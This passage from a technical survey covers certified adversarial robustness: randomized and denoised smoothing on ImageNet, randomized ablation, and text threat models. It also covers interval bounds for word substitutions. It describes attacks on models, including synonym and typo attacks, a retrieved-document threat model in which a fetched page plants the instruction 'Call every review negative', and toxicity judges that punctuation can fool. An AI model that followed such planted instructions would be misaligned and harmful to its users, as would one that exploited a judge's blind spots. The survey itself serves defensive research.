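At σ = 0.05 practically no noisy copies cross the boundary, and the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ limits the radius. At σ = 1, 45% of the copies cross, which leaves only a slim majority. The best σ lies between these values and differs from image to image. Developers have to fix one σ for the whole test set, so published results usually report certified accuracy at several noise levels.

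At σ = 0.25, smoothing certifies a radius of 0.49, almost the full distance of 0.5 to the nearest adversarial example, without access to the weights. IBP certified 0.25 and CROWN one third. Those two methods measure distance by the largest change to any pixel, while smoothing uses Euclidean distance, but in this example the nearest adversarial example is equally far away by both measures. IBP and CROWN also certified the network itself, whereas smoothing certifies the smoothed model.

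### Reaching ImageNet

Delattre and Cao illustrate how layer-by-layer bounds loosen with depth. They use the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. In a linear network with 110 layers, the true constant was about 235, but multiplying each layer's bound gave about 10¹⁰.

Smoothing gets its limit from the noise instead. The formula for p_adv shows that moving the image by d can reduce Φ⁻¹ of A's probability by at most d/σ, whatever f is. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise states that the bounds depend only on the clean probability and the size of the change. A verifier only needs to query the model, so a larger network takes longer per query but doesn't loosen the bounds.

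The base model must, however, recognise very noisy images. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level. Ordinary training doesn't include such images, so Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to the training images. They then certified 500 ImageNet test images with a 50-layer network.

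| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

No other certified method worked on full-resolution ImageNet at the time. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 allowed larger certified radii but lowered clean accuracy by 23 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, where other methods could compete, smoothing certified more images than the linear-relaxation method of Wong and colleagues at all but the smallest radii. This held even when smoothing used the same small network as its base model. Cohen and colleagues attribute the advantage to Wong's training method, which constrains the weights so heavily that many become zero. Smoothing does not restrict the base model's capacity.

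### Removing the noise before classifying

Later work improved how the base model is trained, for example by using adversarial examples found for the smoothed model. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier, a method called denoised smoothing. The theorem allows any function as the base model, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together. A poor denoiser can reduce the certified radius but cannot make the certificate false.

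*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Developers train them to do this by multiplying each clean image by √a and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a, with a different a for each of many noise levels. To match smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, the verifier finds the level at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a, runs the diffusion model once and passes the result to the classifier.

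For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a publicly available diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a publicly available classifier with 305 million, and retrained neither. At each radius, the table compares their result on 1,000 ImageNet images with the best earlier figure they collected from other papers.

| ℓ2 radius | Best earlier certified accuracy | With diffusion denoising | Clean accuracy with denoising |
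|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

Denoising was clearly better than the older methods at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. It was slightly behind at 1.5 and 2.0 in Carlini and colleagues' table, although they describe their lead as lasting up to radius 2. With 1,000 test images, these figures have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two approaches are roughly level at 1.5 and 2.0. At radius 3, the older methods are well ahead.

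Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds false detail when the noise is heavy, so that a picture of one class comes out looking like another. The problem was worse when they ran the usual generation process, which removes noise in many small steps and adds fresh noise at each one. A single step gave blurrier pictures, but the classifier labelled them correctly more often. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per picture.

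The smaller number of samples may also have hurt the results at radius 3. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, a tenth of the earlier standard. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, an image can be certified at radius 3 only if at most 3 of the 10,000 copies (0.03%) are classified differently from the rest. With 100,000 copies, about 100 (0.1%) may differ.

### Results since 2022

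Researchers have since worked on the denoiser's errors and on the computation it requires. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised picture equals the clean one plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. The classifier therefore receives pictures that differ from those it was trained on, and the difference grows with σ. They search for the noise that causes the most damaging errors and train the classifier on the resulting pictures. They report new best certified accuracies for ℓ2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

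Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, remove the separate denoiser. They train one network to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to predict labels directly from noisy images. On ImageNet they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues on average, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, where the earlier method was weakest. Their network also needs about 85 times less computation per prediction.

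Certification is slow because each certificate requires many queries. Cohen's algorithm took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Denoising adds to this time. Lei and colleagues timed a more elaborate diffusion method at 52 minutes for a single picture with 10,000 copies.

Several recent proposals avoid most of the sampling but change the guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates the predicted radii on held-out examples. Such calibration normally controls the error rate over a population of similar inputs, whereas Clopper–Pearson limits the error for each input separately, however unusual it is.

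*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates the noise's effect with a formula. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification and, on CIFAR-10, a certified accuracy of 81.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, which limits the total size of the pixel changes. The best earlier result it lists is 29.2%. Such a large improvement calls for caution, because a linear approximation is accurate only close to the image, and a radius computed from it proves nothing about the real network unless the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

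### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, but much work on bound propagation concerns the ℓ∞ ball. If an image has n values, changing each by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of ε√n. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n.

For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, well above the 50.02% that Gowal and colleagues reached with interval training, though they did so by fine-tuning a classifier pretrained on extra data. At 8/255, interval training did better, certifying 32.04%. The required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and the models of Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% even at 1.5.

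The conversion is much worse for full-size ImageNet images, because √n is 388. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times a pixel's full range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise do not remove the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions that add independent, identically distributed noise to every pixel, the largest certifiable ℓp radius for p > 2 shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√n for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit for any method that uses only how often the classifier outputs each label under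 random noise. A certificate that used more information about the network could in principle avoid this limit.

With Gaussian noise of fixed σ, a bound by Wu and colleagues limits the ℓ2 radius to about 5σ, however large the image. The bound multiplies 5/√n by the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise, and that radius is about σ√n. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites the bound and concludes from the factor 5/√n that the ℓ2 radius falls as images grow. The bound would shrink in this way if the ball's radius stayed fixed instead of σ. Cohen and colleagues add that larger images tolerate a higher σ, since detail at high resolution remains recognisable under noise that would destroy it in a small image.

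### Hiding pixels instead of adding noise

An attacker might instead change a few pixels by any amount, as a sticker on a road sign does. A Gaussian certificate suits this threat poorly because turning one pixel from black to white in all three colours moves the image by an L2 distance of 1.73. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed randomised ablation for such attacks. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels, replaces the rest with a "missing" value, and takes a majority vote over many random choices.

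The proof is simpler than the Gaussian one. Suppose the attacker changes r of the image's m pixels. If none of these is among the k visible pixels, the base model receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. The probability that at least one changed pixel is visible is

**Δ = 1 − C(m − r, k)/C(m, k),**

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from m. The attack can therefore reduce the probability of label A by at most Δ, and the vote is safe whenever p_A − Δ is greater than one half.

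If 45 of a digit image's 784 pixels are kept and the attacker changes 8 pixels of the image, Δ is 0.38 and the certificate requires p_A to exceed 0.88. At 12 changed pixels Δ exceeds one half, so these settings can never certify more than 11. Keeping fewer pixels raises that limit but gives the base model less of the image to recognise. The verifier estimates p_A by sampling and a Clopper–Pearson bound, as before. The proof does not depend on pixel values being numbers, so it applies equally to a sentence with most of its words hidden.

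## Which changes to a text a certificate must cover

An image certificate usually covers a small ball because people cannot see changes of that size, so every picture in the ball has the same correct label. Text has no such ball, because the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) note in *BERT is Robust!* that a change to a text is never completely invisible.

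The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Adding "not" to the review "The film was good fun" reverses the verdict with one word edit, while rewriting it as "I enjoyed every minute" takes five and keeps the verdict. A set that allows any edits up to five words therefore contains both the paraphrase and the opposite opinion, and no accurate classifier can give them the same label.

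### Threat models for text

Designers of certificates have to choose S(x) by some other rule. The table applies the main choices to the same review.

| Threat model | What the attacker may do | "The film was good fun" may become | Attacks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed synonyms | Replace any number of words, each with an entry from that word's list | The movie was great fun | Misspellings, insertions, unlisted synonyms |
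| Character edits | Insert, delete or replace up to k characters | The film was goof fun | Most swaps of whole words |
| Token replacement | Replace up to d tokens with any others | The film was tax fun | Any insertion or deletion |
| Bounded edit distance | Insert, delete or replace up to r tokens | The film was not good fun | Long suffixes, most paraphrases |
| Appended suffix | Add up to m tokens at the end | The film was good fun == oven describe | The same tokens placed anywhere else |
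| Insertions anywhere | Add up to m tokens at any positions | The == film was oven good fun | Replacing or deleting original tokens |
| Ball in embedding space | Move each token's vector by at most ε | The same words with slightly altered vectors | Most word swaps, any insertion |
| Paraphrase | Rewrite the text but keep its meaning | I enjoyed every minute | Added text, such as a suffix |
| Text in a retrieved document | Write anything in up to k of the documents that a program fetches for the model | The same review, but a fetched page reads "Call every review negative" | Changes to the user's own text |

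*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows an attacker to replace every word that has a synonym list at once. Each list contains up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors designed to keep antonyms apart, excluding those that make the sentence much less probable according to a language model. One attack changed 15 words in a review, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky" along the way.

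The attacker can replace a word only with one from the original word's list, and can't then replace the replacement. Without that rule, repeated substitutions could take a word far from its original meaning. By following neighbours of neighbours, Jia and colleagues linked 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that included both "excellent" and "terrible".

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures character edits by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The distance from "mood" to "mooP" is one, but from "film" to "movie" it is five, so a small radius covers typos and leaves out most synonyms.

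Inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only word replacements, so Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) apply the Levenshtein distance to whole words in *CERT-ED*. In one example, an attack inserted words into a spam email at an edit distance of two, within the email's certified radius of three. Covering a 20-word suffix would require a radius of 20, but the median radii in their experiments ranged from 2 to 8. The suffix threat model can allow such long additions because it forbids every other change. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* by Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) describes similar attacks that add a whole sentence without changing the correct answer, in tasks such as question answering.

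A ball in embedding space lets a verifier reuse methods built for images, because embeddings are continuous. However, most points in the ball correspond to no word, and inserting one word shifts every later token. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) write in *AdaptDel* that smoothing methods with embedding-space certificates typically fail to cover edits of any size. For one such method, TextCRS, the *CERT-ED* analysis gives an edit radius of zero on every text longer than two words.

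The set of paraphrases a certificate must cover is hard to define. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses a separate model to generate paraphrases that can change both syntax and wording, but a sample of paraphrases doesn't define which others are allowed. A designer could instead allow every text whose sentence embedding is close to the original's, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this distance depends on the embedding model.

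The threat model for retrieved documents limits how many documents the attacker controls instead of how many edits they make. The attacker can write anything in those documents, so it doesn't matter how much the new text differs from the old. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker controls more documents than the limit.

Attackers can also combine methods, and separate certificates don't cover the combination. For example, a proof for all synonym swaps and another for one typo don't cover a sentence that contains both.

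The choice of which changes to cover also depends on the available proof methods. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that interval bounds need inputs of fixed length, which excludes insertions and deletions. If an attacker may put any word at any position, the intervals must contain every sentence of the same length as the input, even when the attacker may change only one word. Researchers who use interval bounds therefore often limit substitutions to short lists of synonyms.

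### Too many texts to check

Increasing the number of synonyms for each word from four to eight raises the number of variants of a 20-word sentence from 95 trillion to 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A system that classified a million texts per second would need about 385,000 years to check them all. Replacing exactly two of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 allows 190 pairs of positions and 50,256² replacements for each pair, or about 4.8 × 10¹¹ texts, which the same system could check in about five and a half days. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

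Under the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, the median IMDB film review has 10³¹ variants, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. About half the words in the vocabulary have no listed synonym, and the counts would be higher if every word had eight.

Checking every variant of a text individually is practical only for very small sets of variants. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an earlier method for single-character replacements ran the network separately on each variant, which could mean tens of thousands of runs for one text.

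A certificate can cover a very large number of texts and still miss likely attacks. On spam emails, Huang and colleagues compared their edit-distance certificates with certificates for replacements only, and both had a median radius of six words. The median replacement certificate covered about 3 × 10³⁷ texts, and the median edit-distance certificate covered at least 4 × 10³⁸. Nearly all of these texts are strings of unrelated words that nobody would send, while a natural paraphrase of the email could easily need more than six edits.

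### How one typo becomes several token changes

The size of an edit depends on the unit used to measure it. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into pieces. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token. Deleting the "p" gives "develoment", which the tokeniser splits into three tokens, "de", "vel" and "oment". Inserting an "f" gives "develfopment", which becomes four, "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment".

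The first typo is one character edit but three token edits, because it replaces one token and inserts two. The insertions make the sequence longer, so a certificate that only covers replacing the model's tokens can't cover this typo, however large d is.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens across five families of tokenisers, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenisers that keep whole words tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that use smaller units. In a model that reads single characters, replacing one character changes exactly one token.

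Token-based sets also include sequences that ordinary typing never produces. The tokeniser in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) encodes "young" as one token, although "y" followed by "oung" also spells the word. A threat model defined on tokens treats the two encodings as different inputs, but someone typing into a chat window can't choose between them.

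A certificate can avoid some of these problems by counting edits in units that don't depend on the model's tokeniser. Huang and colleagues count words separated by spaces, so misspelling "development" as "develoment" is a single replacement. However, some small changes then count as several edits. Writing "good" as "g o o d" adds only three spaces but counts as four word edits.

Even a correct token count doesn't predict how much an edit affects the model. Tao and colleagues found that word edits moved the model's representation of a sentence about three times as far as character edits at the same token-edit distance.

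### Whether synonym lists preserve meaning

If a listed swap changes the correct answer, a certificate over synonyms requires the model to make a mistake.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested how 378 readers judged texts altered by nine automated word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of unaltered ones. For two attacks that took replacements from a language model's predictions, the share was only 55.4%, close to guessing between positive and negative.

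The attack that Jia and colleagues had used did much better. Readers gave the original label to 84.2% of its texts, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts. They rated how well it preserved meaning at 2.67, the best score of the nine, on a scale where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost". This supports the lists for sentiment, but only for moderate changes, because the attack could alter at most 20% of the words, while the certificates of Jia and colleagues allow every listed word to change.

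Hauser and colleagues applied a stricter test, asking crowd workers to rate on a seven-point scale whether individual swaps preserved the meaning. For the attack by Jin and colleagues, which draws on similar word vectors, only 24% of swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree") when workers saw the surrounding words. If every swap in a text has to pass and the swaps are independent, a text with three swaps passes with probability 0.24³, or 1.4%. Using the number of swaps each attack made, Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

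Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 85.9% of texts altered by the same attack kept their label. The two results are compatible because a substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its label. For example, replacing "superb" with "decent" changes what a reviewer said but may leave the review positive. Synonym lists are therefore easier to justify for broad labels such as sentiment than for tasks that depend on exact wording.

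Many synonym swaps fail because the new word does not match the sense in which the original was used. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps made with WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense, and found that only 20.2% matched the original sense. For example, an attack could replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" with "urge", which fits only a different sense of "recommend".

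Word vectors gave no better lists of substitutes. In the same kind of vector space that Jia and colleagues used, only about one of a word's 30 nearest neighbours was a WordNet synonym for any sense of the word. This result doesn't apply directly to their certificates, because their shorter lists and language-model filter should remove some bad candidates, and WordNet omits some acceptable ones.

### Choosing what must stay the same

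A classifier's certificate protects its label. For a model that writes replies, there are at least three properties to choose from.

One property to certify is that the model refuses a harmful request. A program can check for this by looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that". However, a model could begin with such a phrase and then comply anyway, so a proof about the first few words doesn't cover the rest of the reply.

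A certificate could also guarantee that the reply stays exactly the same. A program can check this without judging meaning, but the requirement is too strict for most uses, since changing "film" to "movie" in a reply would count as a failure. Many systems also choose tokens at random, so replies differ even without an attack. The certificate would have to fix those random choices or apply to a system that always picks the most probable token.

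The property that users usually care about is that the reply is harmless. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmless" that a verifier could use, and researchers dispute whether one is possible. Developers therefore delegate the decision to another model, J, and the certificate becomes

**for all x′ in S(x), J(reply to x′) = harmless.**

This is a precise statement about J's output, but it doesn't imply that the replies are harmless unless J is right about every reply the attacker can cause. High average accuracy is not enough, because the attacker can search for the replies that J gets wrong.

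Certifying J as well doesn't solve the problem, because its certificate could hold even when its verdict is wrong. An attack can also make the first model produce a completely different reply, which J's certificate doesn't cover.

Many word substitution attacks use automatic checks to decide whether an altered text is acceptable, but these checks can miss changes in meaning and errors in grammar. Chiang and Lee tested a sentence encoder that several attacks use to compare meanings. Replacing words with antonyms reduced its similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, a grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. An attack designed to satisfy that checker often succeeded by using wrong verb forms.

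Models that score harmful content have similar weaknesses. Goyal and colleagues describe a test of Google's Perspective, which rates text for toxicity, in which adding full stops or spaces lowered the scores of toxic words. A certificate that defined harm by such a score could hold even if the language model produced insults with extra punctuation.

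## Interval bounds over word substitutions

Interval bound propagation needs a lower and an upper limit for every number that enters the network, but a synonym list is a set of separate words. In 2019, two groups found ways to turn a list of substitutes into such limits. Jia and colleagues put a box around the substitutes' embeddings. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind, used a tighter shape called a simplex, whose corners are the substituted texts.

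### Boxes and corners

Suppose an attacker may replace "good" with "great" or "fine", and the model represents each word by two numbers, a and b. One linear unit in the first layer computes a − b.

| Word | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| great | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| fine | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The box takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, so both a and b range from 1 to 3. The interval rule then gives limits of 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 − 1 = 2 for the unit. The box is too large because it contains points such as (3, 1), which is neither a word nor a mixture of the three words.

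The simplex is the triangle with the three words at its corners. A linear function on a triangle reaches its largest and smallest values at corners, so the verifier computes the unit's output for each word and keeps the smallest and largest, −1 and 1. These bounds are half as far apart as those from the box, and they are exact, even after a ReLU. From the second layer on, the DeepMind method uses ordinary intervals.

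The two methods also certify against different attacks. Jia and colleagues give each word its own box, so their certificates cover texts in which all the listed words change at once. Huang and colleagues cover at most δ substitutions. They use a shape whose corners are the original text and every version with one substitution, and they move each substituted corner δ times as far from the original. When δ is 3, a text with three substitutions is the average of three of the moved corners, so it lies inside the shape.

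If a text has ten words, each with the vectors in the table, and a unit adds up a − b over all ten, the boxes give the range [−20, 20]. If the attacker may change only three words, the true range is [−3, 3], which the simplex gives exactly. The simplex is less accurate when the words differ. For example, if substituting one word can raise the sum by 3 and substituting any other can raise it by 1, three substitutions can raise it by at most 5, but the simplex allows 9.

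Huang and colleagues say that computing a certificate takes two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper. This count omits the work of passing every corner of the input region through the first layer. Their tests on typing errors had up to 722 corners per text.

Jia and colleagues got some of the same benefit by passing each substitute's pretrained vector through an extra trained layer and drawing the box around the results. If that layer computed a − b, its limits before the ReLU would be −1 and 1, as with the simplex. Without the extra layer, or with the box drawn before it, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on film reviews, where giving every review the same label would score about 50%.

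### Convolution, pooling and LSTMs

A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over a sliding window of neighbouring words, so the interval rule for linear layers applies. The rule bounds each window separately, and where windows overlap, the same word can be "great" in one and "fine" in the next. Average pooling takes the mean of all the windows' outputs, so its lower and upper limits are the means of their lower and upper limits.

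An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the words in order and carries a memory c from one to the next:

**new c = f × old c + i × g**

Here g is new content computed from the current word and the network's previous state. The gates f and i, each between 0 and 1, control how much of the old content and the new content to keep, respectively. Both factors in each product have intervals, so the verifier multiplies their end points in all four combinations and takes the smallest and largest results as the product's bounds.

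Suppose c and g lie in [−1, 1], f in [0.5, 0.9] and i in [0.2, 0.6]. The new memory then lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. After another word with the same limits on f, i and g, it lies in [−1.95, 1.95]. Over a long text the interval approaches [−6, 6], and it levels off only because f stays below 1.

Jia and colleagues tested whether training could keep interval bounds tight through the successive steps of an LSTM. They trained the LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 sequences, but these had only about three to ten words.

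They also bounded a simple form of attention that compares the words of two sentences. The softmax weight on a word is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and every other score is at its lower limit.

### Making the bounds usable

Both groups used the certified training of Gowal and colleagues. Huang and colleagues raised the weight on the worst-case loss gradually from 0 to 0.75. Jia and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for film reviews and also enlarged each box during training, from a single point at the original word to full size, as a factor ε rose from 0 to 1.

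The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews when they left out parts of this schedule.

| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and loss weight both grow | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full-size box from the start | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Full loss weight from the start | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Both at full value from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

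Jia and colleagues conclude that growing the box slowly is important, but the last row shows that the bag-of-words model and the LSTM did almost as well without any schedule. Performance dropped most when the box was at full size while the loss weight was still rising.

### Results when every word can change

Jia and colleagues used two tasks in their evaluation. The first was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 1,000 test reviews. The second, SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has 9,824 test pairs, and the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair.

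The experiments compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four copies of each example, with words randomly substituted, to the training set. The attack was a genetic algorithm that kept 60 altered versions of a text and changed and combined them over 40 rounds. Each cell gives accuracy under this attack, followed by certified accuracy.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
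|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

Worst-case robustness on the test reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the certified convolutional network, but could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8% for the attention model trained on augmented data. Augmentation was nearly as effective as certified training against the attack on SNLI, where the attacker could change words in only one short sentence, but much less effective on reviews, which can run to hundreds of words.

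Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and the bag-of-words model's clean accuracy on SNLI from 83% to 79%. The certified convolutional network scored only 86% on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

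These models were small even for 2019, when BERT had 110 million parameters. The bag-of-words classifier for IMDB, for example, averages the word vectors and applies a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from which they drew substitutes, because otherwise a model could have obtained certificates by relying on words the attacker was not allowed to change.

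### Results for a few typos or synonyms

Huang and colleagues tested networks with a single convolutional layer on SST, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and on AG News, which has four topics. Synonyms came from a paraphrase database. A typo replaced a character with one fixed neighbour on an American keyboard.

Having so few options made it possible to check every variant of a text and measure worst-case robustness exactly, although one SST sentence had 1,436,026 variants with up to three typos. The table compares four kinds of training by accuracy on clean text, under the HotFlip attack and under the exhaustive check.

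| Test | Accuracy | Ordinary | Data augmentation | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | Clean | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| SST, up to 3 typos | HotFlip | 36.5% | 37.8% | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 typos | Exhaustive | 10.3% | 13.7% | 25.8% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Clean | 84.8% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | HotFlip | 71.3% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 77.2% |
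| SST, up to 3 synonyms | Exhaustive | 69.8% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | Clean | 89.5% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | HotFlip | 75.4% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | Exhaustive | 65.1% | 72.0% | 81.6% | 87.1% |

On SST with typos, adversarial training has slightly higher accuracy than certified training under the HotFlip attack, 74.9% against 73.1%. An exhaustive check lowers the accuracy of adversarial training to 25.8%, while certified training stays at 73.1%. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction positive. For synonyms, where the substitution sets are much smaller, the two kinds of training differ by only two points.

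Huang and colleagues replaced the standard word vectors with vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, which shrinks the simplex. For an ordinarily trained network and one substitution, this raised the share of sentences that interval bounds could certify by up to 33.2%. They warned that the bounds would probably loosen in networks with more layers.

### Why interval bounds did not pass to BERT

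In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried the method of Jia and colleagues on a convolutional network and on BERT. With the convolutional network, the method certified 83.81% of Yelp reviews and 68.60% of IMDB reviews. The IMDB figure is lower than the original 74.2%, probably in part because Zhao and colleagues dropped the language-model filter, which gave the attacker more substitutes. They list the BERT result as not available, explaining that the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

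This is consistent with the ρᵏ growth over k layers described for image classifiers. The standard BERT model has 12 layers. If each one only doubled the width of the intervals, the final intervals would be 4,096 times as wide as the initial ones. A missing table entry is weak evidence that no training procedure could work, but Zhao and colleagues designed their own method to avoid the problem, keeping interval bounds for a shallow convolutional encoder and using randomised smoothing for BERT itself.

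Research on deterministic certificates for substitutions has continued on small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how fast the output of an LSTM or convolutional network can change with its inputs. For a change of δⱼ in each input coordinate j, their bound is

**change in output ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|**

where Mⱼ is the largest slope in coordinate j anywhere in the input region, and Tⱼₖ is the largest rate at which that slope changes as coordinate k varies. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo data set, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that uses M alone. The formula itself can't explain the gain. If the straight path between the two inputs stays in the region, the first sum is already a valid bound, and the second can only make it larger. Any improvement would have to come from training, which penalises both M and T and so produces a smoother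 network.

### A limit on the effect of each edit

Interval bounds do not directly handle insertions and deletions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cover these edits with a Lipschitz constant G, an upper bound on how much one character edit can change the classifier's margin. If the margin is 7.5 and G is 3, two edits can lower the margin by at most 6, so the label cannot change, but three might lower it by 9. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, which is two edits in this example.

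The usual Lipschitz constant is defined for vectors of real numbers and, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, does not directly apply to text. The Levenshtein distance compares strings of characters, but a network's inner layers produce sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the ERP distance, which extends the Levenshtein distance to such sequences. It is the smallest total over all ways of aligning two sequences, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its length.

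Their method, LipsLev, then limits how much each part of a convolutional classifier can magnify this distance:

1. In the embedding layer, an insertion or deletion costs at most the length of the longest character vector, and a replacement costs at most the largest distance between two character vectors. The larger of these is the layer's constant.
2. A convolutional layer has one weight matrix for each position in its window. Its constant is the sum of the matrices' norms, because an edited character can pass through every position.
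3. The ReLU, and the sum over the text that follows, add nothing.
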